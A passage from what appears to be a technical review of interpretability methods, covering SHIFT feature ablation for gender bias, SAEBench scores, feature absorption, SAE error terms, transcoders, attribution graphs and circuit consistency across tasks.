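The keyword classifier's only input is how similar a biography is to 20 words such as "hospital" and "tenure". The two rows with ablations chosen from balanced data have an advantage over SHIFT because the researchers used gender labels to find the units that most influence gender accuracy. SHIFT used human judgement without those labels, and it did as well on profession and better on the worst group.

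Since the four groups are equally large, the first two columns also reveal where the improvement came from. Let $p$ be the accuracy on people who fit the training pattern (male professors and female nurses) and $q$ the accuracy on the others. Then

$$\text{profession} = \frac{p + q}{2}, \qquad \text{gender} = \frac{p + (1 - q)}{2}.$$

For the original classifier, this gives $p$ = 99.3 per cent and $q$ = 24.5 per cent. After SHIFT, $p$ is 92.5 per cent and $q$ is 84.5 per cent. Removing the features lowered accuracy by about 7 points for people who fit the pattern and raised it by 60 points for those who did not.

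Retraining also tests the removal. The researchers kept the 55 features at zero and retrained the final linear classifier on the same male professors and female nurses. Gender still predicted every label, so any gender information left in the activations would have helped the new classifier. But gender accuracy fell slightly, to 52.0 per cent, so the new classifier cannot have relied much on such information.

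Yin and colleagues also report SHIFT results for two larger models. For Pythia-70M, they list 49 ablated features while Marks and colleagues list 55, but the reported accuracies are the same.

| Model | Features ablated | Profession, before and after | Worst group, before and after | Worst group, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 55 | 61.9% → 88.5% | 24.4% → 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65 | 69.6% → 72.8% | 4.1% → 43.7% | 92.4% |
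| Gemma-2-9B | 71 | 70.8% → 77.1% | 23.4% → 67.9% | 90.3% |

In both Gemma models, gender accuracy fell to within three points of 50 per cent, so the ablation removed the bias. However, profession accuracy barely rose in Gemma-2-2B. A retrained classifier could still use the information about profession, but the original classifier apparently relied so heavily on gender that it had little else to use once gender was removed. Regression circuits gave a similar pattern. After removing 55 features from Gemma-2-2B, but before retraining the classifier, Yin and colleagues obtained a profession accuracy of 77.5 per cent and a worst-group accuracy of 50.5 per cent.

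### Whether the gender test is too easy

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that the Bias in Bios dataset of biographies is too simple to validate SHIFT. Deleting gendered words from the biographies works about as well as removing features, and many of the circuit's features only detect gendered pronouns or names.

The criticism undermines the claim that SHIFT is better than simpler methods, but not the evidence that the ablation worked, since the classifier could have recovered gender from features outside the circuit and did not. However, a concept that consists mostly of a few words is probably easier to remove than one a model has to infer from a whole passage.

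Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether one use of a concept can be removed while another is kept. They used Gemma-2-9B and tasks that link demographic groups to names, professions and education levels, and tried to remove stereotypes without stopping the model from recognizing which group a name suggests. Ablating features chosen by attribution reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions without lowering accuracy at recognizing names. For stereotypes about education, features chosen by correlation worked better. The stereotypes therefore depend partly on features that the model does not need for recognition, but no single way of choosing features identified them for every kind of bias.

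### Removing the top N features

SHIFT requires a person to judge each feature, which makes it hard to repeat for hundreds of SAEs. SAEBench, a benchmark for comparing SAEs, replaces the person with a ranking. Its test for spurious correlations starts from a classifier trained on biased data, ranks features by their effect on a linear probe for the unwanted concept, and ablates the top $N$. (A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one concept from a model's activations.) The score is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

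$$S = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{biased}}}.$$

Here $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. If the classifier trained on balanced data is the oracle for the SHIFT results above, the formula gives (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 86 per cent, for Pythia-70M. It gives only 13 per cent for Gemma-2-2B, whose oracle scores 95.1 per cent. The score therefore depends on both how much of the unwanted concept the ablation removes and how well the original classifier works without that concept.

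A second SAEBench test avoids biased data. It trains a probe for each of several classes, ablates the top $N$ features for one class, and compares the drop in that probe's accuracy with the average drop for the other probes. If ablating the features for nurses lowers the nurse probe's accuracy by 30 points and the other probes' accuracy by 4 points on average, the difference is 26 points. The score is the average of this difference over all classes.

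Researchers can run both tests at several values of $N$ to help estimate how many features a concept needs. An SAE that represents a concept with five features should score well at $N = 5$, while one that spreads it over 50 features will need a larger $N$. As in the agreement experiments, the smallest $N$ that removes a concept may be lower than the number of features needed to preserve it.

### Removing backgrounds from image classifiers

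Researchers have tried similar edits on vision transformers using Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs in which waterbirds usually appear on water and landbirds on land. Classifiers trained on it tend to use the background to identify the bird, so they do badly on waterbirds that appear on land.

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), removing features at a single layer helped only a little. Ablating features at layer 5 worked best, raising accuracy on the worst group from 22.4 to 36.6 per cent. At several other layers, the same procedure changed accuracy by less than a percentage point. Background information may reach the output through features at many layers, so removing it at one layer would leave the other routes open.

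Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, removed concepts across layers instead. They used cross-layer transcoders, sparse dictionaries that read the MLP input at one layer and help predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. They found one circuit for training images with water in the background and another for those with land. They then mean-ablated the features that appeared in only one circuit, assuming that these represent the background and that features in both circuits identify birds.

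Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 48 to 71 per cent, while that on landbirds on land fell from 98 to 95 per cent. The same procedure with SAEs reached 53 or 56 per cent on the waterbirds, depending on the type of SAE. Unlike SHIFT, the method does not require anyone to read the features, but it relies on a rough assumption. If most birds on water have webbed feet, a feature for webbed feet might appear only in the water circuit, and the method would remove it even though it is useful.

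For each of 50 ImageNet classes, Chen, Li and Peng also ablated the ten upstream features with the strongest connections in the class's circuit. Mean accuracy fell from 60 to 22 per cent in the CLIP model, but only from 76 to 62 per cent in DINO. Ablating ten random features had little effect in either model. Many classes in CLIP thus depend heavily on ten features. Either DINO has more features that can replace the ablated ones, or the method finds its important features less reliably.

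*Inside the Visual Mind* (2026) also makes edits using SAEs, and labels their features from a vocabulary of 16,000 visual concepts. These edits raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 48.2 per cent. SAEs can therefore support large corrections on this dataset too, and the weaker SAE results above may be due as much to how researchers chose the features as to the dictionaries.

### Feature absorption

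Removal can fail because a feature does not cover the whole concept its label names. Chanin and colleagues (2024) studied this in tasks where a language model has to give the first letter of a word. They found features that seem to detect words starting with a particular letter but stay off for some of those words. For example, a "starts with E" feature might not activate on "elephant" because a separate feature for elephants activates instead and also encodes the first letter. They call this feature absorption.

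The sparsity penalty in SAE training encourages absorption. Suppose an activation is the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, one for "starts with E" and one for the meaning "elephant". If each vector has its own feature, both features have activation 1 and add 2 to the penalty. If the elephant feature instead points halfway between the two vectors, it can reproduce the whole activation alone, with activation $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41). The reconstruction is equally accurate, but the penalty is smaller and only one feature is active.

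The word "elephant" always starts with E, so the SAE can merge "starts with E" into its "elephant" feature without losing anything. If researchers then ablate the general "starts with E" feature, the model can still spell "elephant". If they keep only the general feature, the circuit fails on "elephant" but works on most other words that start with E. A complete circuit for the letter E would need a separate feature for each absorbed word, and some of those words may be too rare to affect an average score.

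### Words that start with "E"

A later experiment with Gemma-2-2B examined how often a small circuit would miss the most important feature for a particular word. The prompts gave the first letters of two words and asked for the first letter of a third, which was always E. The measure was the logit for E minus the average logit for the other 25 letters:

$$m = \text{logit}(E) - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{\ell \neq E} \text{logit}(\ell).$$

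The researchers scored each feature of one SAE, at layer 5 of the residual stream, by multiplying its activation by its gradient. Over 5,000 prompts, two features had average scores about ten times higher than any other feature's. A method that ranks features by their average effect would select these two first, and a very sparse circuit might contain only them.

On about 20 per cent of the prompts, however, the highest-scoring feature was neither of the two, as with one word beginning with "Env". If absorption explained these cases, the missing feature should point partly in the same direction as the general ones. In the elephant example, the merged feature has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the "starts with E" direction. But the missing feature had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with either main feature in only 6 per cent of the failures.

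That threshold is very low. In the 2,304-dimensional residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, about one random direction in nine would exceed it for a given feature, and about 22 per cent would exceed it for at least one of two features. Nearly a quarter of the SAE's features also exceed it for at least one of the two. The missing features therefore resemble the main ones even less than randomly chosen features do. The comparison counts only positive similarity, so some of the missing features may point partly in the opposite direction instead of being perpendicular.

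The researchers suggest that the missing features may be backups that promote the letter E when the main ones are inactive. They did not test this by ablation. The scores are gradient estimates, and the two main features may still contribute on prompts where another feature ranks first. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about finding missing features by searching for directions similar to those already in the circuit, because such a search would find nothing for most of these words.

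### Overlapping effects in a single-cell model

To find out whether features can replace each other, researchers have to ablate them separately and together. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, did this in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells. Each token is a gene, and many of the SAE features correspond to known biological processes, such as cell division. Kendiukhov chose eight sets of three features, seven of them from a single process, set the features to zero one at a time, in pairs and all together, and measured how much the SAE features at layer 17 changed.

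The redundancy ratio compares the joint effect with the sum of the separate ones:

$$R = \frac{E(ABC)}{E(A) + E(B) + E(C)}.$$

The ratio of the joint effect to the sum of the individual effects was 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triplets from the same process, where 1 means that the effects add up. Once two features were removed, removing the third usually made little further difference. The joint effect on individual later features exceeded the sum in only seven of 5,000 cases.

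The ratio of the joint effect to the sum of the individual effects falls from 0.74 for pairs of features to 0.59 for triplets. Kendiukhov concludes that redundancy deepens as more features are removed, but most of this fall would occur even if the third feature added as much as the second. If each feature has an effect of 1 alone, a pair has a joint effect of 1.48, so the second feature adds 0.48. If the third also added 0.48, the ratio for triplets would be 1.96/3, or 0.65, which is only slightly higher than the measured 0.59.

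The word "redundancy" is also misleading if it suggests backup features. When either of two features is enough to produce the output, removing one has no effect and removing both has a large one, so the joint effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects. Geneformer almost never behaved this way. A ratio below 1 is expected if the later features require both inputs. For the product $ab$, with $a$ and $b$ both equal to 1, removing either feature reduces the output from 1 to 0, and removing both does no more, so the ratio is 0.5. The results therefore do not support Kendiukhov's further conclusion that the model contains no operations that require several features at once.

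The one triplet that mixed features from two processes had a ratio of 0.56, about the same as the others. If the overlap arose because several features describe the same process, the features in this triplet should have overlapped less. The overlap may instead come from how later layers combine any large changes, though one triplet is too little evidence to settle this.

Because effects overlap, adding up the scores of a circuit's features can also overestimate the circuit's importance. When the ratio of joint to summed effects is 0.59, three features with an effect of 1 each have a joint effect of 1.77, not 3. In a separate experiment, Kendiukhov ablated each of 4,065 features at layer 5 to see which later features changed. Of the 20 features that affected the most others, eight did not match any known biological process. Someone choosing features to remove by their labels, as in SHIFT,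 would have had no basis for judging those eight.

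## The part of the model that the features do not capture

An SAE never reconstructs an activation exactly, so researchers have to decide what to do with the error term. Keeping it leaves parts in the circuit that nobody can interpret, while dropping it means they are testing an altered model.

### Error terms as nodes

Marks and colleagues use the same threshold to select error nodes and features. The error terms in Pythia-70M hold only 1 to 15 per cent of the variance, but variance doesn't reliably show how much a task depends on them. If the subject's grammatical number accounts for 1 per cent of an activation's variance, an SAE could reconstruct the other 99 per cent and still lose all the information about the subject that verb agreement requires.

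To measure this dependence, Marks and colleagues removed error nodes from their agreement circuits. Removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model, and even large circuits could not match their earlier performance. Removing only the attention and MLP errors did less harm, probably because each attention or MLP output is one addition to the residual stream, which carries everything that passes from one layer to the next. Losses in the stream also accumulate. If every residual SAE preserved 95 per cent of the information a task needs, the six in Pythia-70M would preserve 74 per cent, and the 26 in Gemma-2-2B only 26 per cent.

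### Why a worse autoencoder can give a smaller circuit

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* argues that, without error nodes, a better SAE gives a more faithful circuit for the same number of nodes. When error nodes are included, a worse SAE can give the more faithful circuit, because whatever it fails to represent goes into a single node.

Suppose a good SAE uses ten features to represent whether the subject is singular or plural at one point in the model. A circuit needs all ten to preserve that information. If a worse SAE misses the concept entirely, the error term carries it, and the circuit needs one node instead of ten. At the extreme, a dictionary with no features would leave the whole activation, apart from a constant, in the error term. Pythia-70M has 18 SAEs, so a six-token sentence would have 18 × 6 = 108 error nodes, and keeping them all would keep the entire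 model. This circuit would be perfectly faithful and about the same size as the real agreement circuits, but would explain nothing about how the model computes agreement.

Marks and colleagues defend error nodes because a circuit that includes them shows exactly how much of a behaviour comes from features and how much from parts that the SAEs have not yet captured. They also noticed that error nodes accounted for a smaller share of the total effect with better SAEs, and suggested using this share to measure SAE quality. This defence answers the objection only if a paper reports the share as well as the number of nodes and the faithfulness score.

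The Gemma project avoids the problem by leaving out error nodes, and fewer losses accumulate because it uses only four SAEs. Its circuit with 95 per cent faithfulness had to pass everything through features, so the four SAEs must capture nearly all the information needed for that task. However, such circuits do not show where or how the model computes this information.

### Replacing an activation with its reconstruction

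Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, developed a statistical guarantee for a model that runs without an error term. They replace the activation at one layer with its SAE reconstruction and let the later layers run as usual. From measurements on this altered model, they calculate an upper bound on the original model's average loss, meaning the negative log-probability of the correct next token in bits:

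$$R(M) \le \hat{R}(\text{altered}) + \hat{\epsilon} + \Delta\,\hat{\eta} + \text{sampling terms}.$$

Here $\hat{R}(\text{altered})$ is the altered model's measured loss, and $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the average absolute difference between the two models' losses. The altered model may use only features that appeared in a separate calibration text. The number $\hat{\eta}$ is the share of test samples that require a feature outside that set, and $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference in loss, about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B. The sampling terms shrink as the number of test samples grows.

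The bound holds with a probability chosen in advance if the test sequences are independent samples from the same distribution. It also requires a loss that cannot become infinite, so Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal mix every prediction equally with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. They call a bound informative if it is lower than the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability. For Llama-3-8B, that loss is 16.97 bits.

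GPT-2 small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B passed at the layers first tested, but Llama's result depended strongly on the layer. The last column gives the value the bound would approach with unlimited test data.

| Layer of Llama-3-8B | Loss of altered model (bits) | Same top token as original | Bound with unlimited data (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.7 | 0.8% | 26.3 |
| 12 | 12.1 | 14.7% | 19.3 |
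| 16 | 10.7 | 18.1% | 17.05 |
| 20 | 8.7 | 36.2% | 12.5 |
| 24 | 7.9 | 46.6% | 10.7 |
| 30 | 6.2 | 67.0% | 7.2 |

The original model's loss is 5.3 bits. At layer 16 and the earlier layers tested, no amount of data would make the bound informative. The bound could be informative at layer 20, although the altered model agrees with the original on the most likely token only about a third of the time.

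The test is this lenient because a model that gives every token the same probability is easy to beat. The formula does count the damage twice, which makes the test harder to pass: the altered model's loss is roughly the original loss plus $\hat{\epsilon}$, and the formula then adds $\hat{\epsilon}$ again. Even so, with unlimited data and no features missing from the calibration text, an SAE passes as long as

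$$5.3 + 2\hat{\epsilon} < 16.97,$$

which allows it to add up to 5.8 bits per token. An increase of that size means that the probability of the correct token falls more than 50-fold on a typical token. Passing is therefore weak evidence that an SAE captures what the model uses, though failing is a clear warning.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also measured how the reconstruction error changed through the later layers. When they replaced the activation at layer 4 or 8 with its reconstruction, the difference from the original model grew sharply within one or two layers. When they did this at layer 24 or later, the difference started small and barely grew. So in Llama, reconstructions at early layers are less accurate, and later layers amplify their errors. GPT-2 small varied much less between layers, so the pattern may depend on the model or on how its SAEs were trained. The evaluation also kept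 only the 64 largest features on each token, regardless of the rule the SAE had used in training, which may have made some reconstructions worse.

The guarantee applies to a whole dictionary, not to a circuit. In Llama at layer 30, the calibration text activated 130,700 of the 131,072 features, and the altered model could use all of them. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal make claims only about predictions, not about what individual features mean or cause.

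Even when features account for much of a prediction, they may not explain it. Researchers repeated the gradient-based search on five prompts in GPT-2 small and found that the strongest feature matched the model's top prediction on only two, a closing parenthesis after "Copyright (C" and "question" in Hamlet's line. The strongest edges into these two features came mostly from others with no clear meaning. Five prompts are too few for a general conclusion, but the researchers suspected that SAEs describe each point in the model too separately from the others for the edges between features to form an explanation.

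### Transcoders

An SAE describes the activations before and after an MLP but not the computation between them. To connect a feature before the MLP with one after it, researchers need the gradient through the MLP, which depends on the input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on one sentence. Researchers cannot tell from the gradient on that sentence whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do.

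A transcoder avoids this by replacing the MLP. It is a wider MLP with few active units, and its training minimizes

$$\|\text{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) - \text{TC}(\mathbf{x})\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{z}(\mathbf{x})\|_1,$$

where $\text{TC}(\mathbf{x})$ is the transcoder's output and $\mathbf{z}(\mathbf{x})$ contains its feature activations. Each feature has an encoder vector $\mathbf{e}$, which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector $\mathbf{d}$, which it adds to the output. At the same token position, the direct contribution of feature $i$ in one layer to feature $j$ in a later layer is

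$$z_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}_j).$$

If feature $i$ has activation $z_i = 3$ and the dot product is 0.5, feature $i$ adds 1.5 to the input of feature $j$. The dot product depends only on the trained weights, so it is the same for every input, but the amount added changes with $z_i$.

Transcoder features seem about as interpretable as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random features of each kind from Pythia-410M without knowing which were which, and found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features.

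A transcoder can produce the same output as an MLP by a different method. A note published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for interpretability research, studies this with a model that computes the absolute value of each number in its input, using two neurons per number. Suppose one input with 20 nonzero numbers occurs very often in the training data. A transcoder that copied the model's method would need 20 active features for this input, but a single feature that recognizes the whole input and writes the whole answer would produce the same output. The sparsity penalty favours the single feature, although the model contains no such mechanism.

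### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built circuits from cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), whose features can write to the MLP outputs of their own layer and all later layers. When they replaced every MLP in an 18-layer language model with the largest CLT, the resulting "replacement model" had the same most likely next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, so it left out the easiest predictions.

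Half is too few for explaining individual predictions, so Ameisen and colleagues build a separate local replacement model for each prompt. They add back the CLT's errors on that prompt and fix the attention patterns and normalization divisors at their original values. The local model then gives exactly the same output as the original model. Because the added errors guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

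With these values fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and researchers can draw the contributions as an attribution graph. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. For example, the 18-layer model continues "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph for this prompt, the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features that promote the word's first letter, and those features lead to a feature that promotes "DAG".

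Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model should predict "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the output but leaves out the interesting step, in which the model finds the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues report many cases in which this limitation made their graphs essentially useless.

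Error nodes have no incoming edges, so researchers cannot trace a path back past one. When Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a malware request with scrambled capitals and spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the team could not trace what led the model to refuse.

### The replacement and completeness scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph's influence passes through features instead of errors. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, give the definitions in full. If $A_{vu}$ is the direct effect of node $u$ on node $v$, the first step is to convert the effects into shares:

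$$\hat{A}_{vu} = \frac{|A_{vu}|}{\sum_{u'} |A_{vu'}|}, \qquad B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots$$

The matrix $B$ adds up the influence along paths of every length. The replacement score is the total influence of the prompt's tokens on the output $t$:

$$\text{Replacement} = \sum_{e} B_{te}.$$

The sum runs over the token nodes $e$. Because errors have no inputs, every path from a token to the output passes only through features. The completeness score instead averages the share of each node's input that comes from sources other than errors, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. This score is unrelated to the completeness test of what the rest of the model can do after a circuit is removed, and here a higher score is better.

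Suppose the output receives 80 per cent of its input from a feature and 20 per cent from an error, and the feature receives half its input from a token and half from another error. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. The completeness score is between 0.5 and 0.8, because it counts a step from a feature or token even if an error enters the path elsewhere.

Influence from errors lowers both scores, so a worse dictionary does not score better when more of the information ends up in its error terms. But the scores use absolute values, so they can understate the role of errors. If a node receives +5 and −4 from features and +1 from an error, the error provides half of the net input but counts as only a tenth of the influence.

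With ten million features in the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues report these results for a CLT and for separate transcoders at each layer:

| Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 |
| Separate transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 |

The completeness scores are almost equal, so the CLT captures little more of each step. Its replacement score is higher mainly because its paths have fewer steps. If every step keeps the share given by the completeness score, a path of 2.3 steps keeps 0.80^2.3, or 0.60, and a path of 3.7 steps keeps 0.78^3.7, or 0.40. Both are close to the measured replacement scores. The higher score is therefore a real improvement only if the model itself takes so few steps.

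Researchers usually prune a graph before reading it, and the pruned nodes count as errors. For one acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, one with 55 nodes scored 0.70, and one with 27 scored 0.58. These scores cannot be compared with faithfulness scores, because completeness is calculated by adding up influence within the graph, while faithfulness is measured by running the model with everything outside the circuit ablated.

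Zhuo and colleagues trained four kinds of CLT on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers, and evaluated each on the same 100 prompts. They differ in the rule that decides which features are active. JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold, while the TopK rules keep the features with the largest scores.

| Rule | Active features per token | Unexplained variance | Replacement | Completeness |
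|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK within each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| TopK over a whole batch | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| TopK across all layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

All four dictionaries leave more than a quarter of the variance of the MLP outputs unexplained. The threshold CLT reconstructs these outputs worst but has the second-best scores. Zhuo and colleagues attribute its scores to its larger number of active features, which gives influence more paths that avoid the errors. The scores are therefore easiest to interpret when the dictionaries compared have the same number of active features.

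To check whether the graphs describe the original model, Ameisen and colleagues changed features and measured the effects. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. When they made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original, the resulting changes in activation had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. An edge between nearby features is therefore better supported than a long path through the graph.

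### Whether cross-layer transcoders skip steps

Ameisen and colleagues regard the short paths mainly as an advantage. On a prompt asking for the country whose capital is Copenhagen, separate transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT reduced the chain to features in layer 1, which makes the graph easier to read and less likely to break where one dictionary lacks the feature. But they acknowledge that the CLT also hid a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. If the original model contains this loop, the CLT's graph misrepresents how the model works.

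Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, argue that the training objective encourages such mistakes. They built a two-layer network by hand that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) from four inputs of +1 or −1, where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

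ReLU sets negative values to zero, so one of $e$ and $f$ is 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ, and one of $g$ and $h$ is 1 if $c$ and $d$ differ. The second layer computes $\text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which is 1 only if $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$.

Lange and colleagues then trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly but used no features in the second layer. Four features in the first layer activated on the four inputs for which the answer is true and wrote the final answer directly, while four others activated on pairs whose inputs were equal. The resulting circuit is a one-step lookup table, whereas the network computes the answer in two steps. A separate transcoder for each layer learned the second step correctly.

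The CLT tends to learn the shortcut because training does little to discourage a feature from writing to another layer. The sparsity penalty of Ameisen and colleagues depends on the length of the vector formed by joining all of a feature's decoder vectors. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers, the joined vector has length $\sqrt{9} = 3$, while nine separate features that each write to one layer would have a total length of 9. With TopK, the difference is larger still, since the rule counts only active features, regardless of how many layers they write to.

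Lange and colleagues found signs of the same tendency in language models. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while separate transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In CLT graphs for Gemma-2-2B, layers 0 and 1 accounted for nearly all of the contribution to the output. With separate transcoders, the contribution grew steadily with depth.

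The two kinds of dictionary can also lead to opposite explanations of the same behaviour. Gemma-2-2B has memorized the MIT software licence and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". With separate transcoders, the graph contained general features for lists of present-tense verbs and features that promote forms of "sell". Reversing the verb features changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence, so these features are not specific to the memorized text. The CLT graph had no equivalent of these verb features, so the prediction looked like pure memorization.

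Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence from real models is indirect. Nobody knows the true circuit for the licence, and the separate transcoders may have added a step that the model does not take. One reader suggested that the CLT had simply missed one feature. Another wanted the toy network tested on inputs other than +1 and −1, arguing that a wrong circuit matters mainly if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. Lange and colleagues replied that two methods could give the same output for every input and still work differently, as with two ways of multiplying numbers.

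The results for Qwen3-8B-Base support only part of the argument. With TopK applied across all layers, the number of active features peaked at 14.4 in layer 16, where reconstruction is hard, and fell to 0.9 in the last layer. The first layers had more active features than the difficulty of reconstruction there would suggest. Zhuo and colleagues attribute both this excess and the shortage in the last layers to the ease of writing to later layers. But the features were not concentrated in the first layer the way they were in GPT-2 small.

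As a remedy, Lange and colleagues propose penalizing each layer's decoder vector separately, so that a feature writing to nine layers gets a penalty of 9 instead of 3. A reader who tried this informally on Qwen 3 saw little change in how the active features were spread over the layers, which suggests that the joined penalty may not be the main cause.

In individual cases, an ablation could show whether two layers merely strengthen the same feature or the later layer transforms a result computed by the earlier one. Researchers would leave both layers running but block what the later one reads from the earlier one. The behaviour should survive if the layers only strengthen the same feature. If it fails, the later layer depends on the earlier one's result, and a circuit that shows a single step is wrong. Blocking this connection breaks the computation in the toy network, but Lange and colleagues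 have not yet run the test on a language model.

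## Whether a circuit recurs across examples, tasks and methods

Experiments that keep or remove a circuit test one fixed set of nodes and usually average the results over many inputs. They don't show whether the model uses those nodes on every input, whether unrelated tasks also depend on them, or whether a different search method would have selected them. Li and Subramani studied whether circuits recur across examples and tasks in five models, using attention heads, MLP blocks and MLP neurons, and repeated the experiments with SAE features in Gemma-2-2B.

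### Measures of consistency and specificity

The six tasks are two-digit addition, logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", sentences like the one about Mary and John, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects (CopyColors), and an easy and a hard set of multiple-choice science questions (ARC Easy and ARC Challenge). For each task, the consensus circuit $S_P$ again contains every node that appears in at least a share $P$ of the $n$ single-example circuits $C_i$. Li and Subramani measure consistency by the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the consensus circuit:

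$$\text{Reuse}@P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

If an example's circuit has 1,000 nodes and the consensus circuit contains 200 of them, the reuse for that example is 20 per cent.

To test necessity, they set the consensus circuit to zero and measure accuracy on 200 other examples. Removing any large set of nodes does some damage, so they also remove a random set $R$ of the same size from outside the circuit:

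$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(\text{without } R) - \text{acc}(\text{without } S_P)}{\text{acc}(\text{full model})}.$$

If the full model is 80 per cent accurate, and accuracy falls to 72 per cent without the random set and 20 per cent without the circuit, necessity is (72 − 20)/80, or 0.65.

A node that every task needs would pass this test on all six tasks while revealing little about any of them. Li and Subramani therefore also compare circuits between tasks. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the accuracy that task $A$ loses when they remove task $B$'s circuit, the specificity gap of task $A$ is

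$$G_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B.$$

Suppose removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 90 points, and removing any one of the other five circuits lowers it by 30. The gap is 60 points. A gap of 0 means a task depends on its own circuit no more than on other tasks' circuits.

### Features, neurons and components in Gemma-2-2B

The feature experiments use one SAE on the residual stream after each of the model's 26 layers, with 425,984 features in total. Li and Subramani kept the error terms at their original values when they removed features. The table gives results at their main setting, in which each example's circuit contains the top 10 per cent of nodes by EAP-IG score and the consensus circuit contains the nodes that appear in at least half of those circuits. The specificity gap is a percentage of each task's original accuracy.

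| | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate nodes | 234 | 239,616 | 425,984 |
| Average consensus circuit | About 23 | 2,242 | 226 |
| Reuse | 91–100% on every task | 9.4% on average | 17.3% on average |
| Average specificity gap | −0.2% | 29.7% | 28.3% |

High reuse of components is almost guaranteed in this model. The top 10 per cent is 24 components, and in a typical addition example nearly all of them are MLP blocks. The model has only 26 MLP blocks, so any two sets of 24 share at least 22. Removing nearly every MLP block also damages any task, which explains the gap of about 0. Component circuits in the Llama and Qwen models include many attention heads but are hardly more specific. The average gap for EAP-IG component circuits across all five models is 0.7 points.

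Component reuse can be high even when the model cannot do the task. Li and Subramani tracked the components of OLMo-2-1B, another small open model, through its training. Reuse was highest near the start, when accuracy on most of the tasks was still close to chance.

Feature circuits were much less consistent. Reuse was 41 per cent for addition, 29 per cent for CopyColors, 22 per cent for the name task and 2 to 5 per cent for the other three. Addition accounts for most of features' advantage over neurons, whose reuse on that task was 4 per cent. Without addition, the averages are 12.6 per cent for features and 10.5 per cent for neurons. When Li and Subramani required a feature to appear in three quarters of the examples instead of half, reuse was at most 8.4 per cent on any task.

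Feature circuits were about a tenth of the size of neuron circuits, partly because of the selection rule. A feature gets a score only if its activation differs between the two prompts of a pair, which leaves 10,700 to 31,100 candidates per example. The top 10 per cent is therefore about 1,070 to 3,110 features, compared with about 24,000 neurons. This makes the neuron circuit of a single example 8 to 22 times as large as the feature circuit, even before a consensus is taken. Li and Subramani also tested the consensus circuits only by removing them, so the faithfulness of a circuit made up of the 226 features is unknown.

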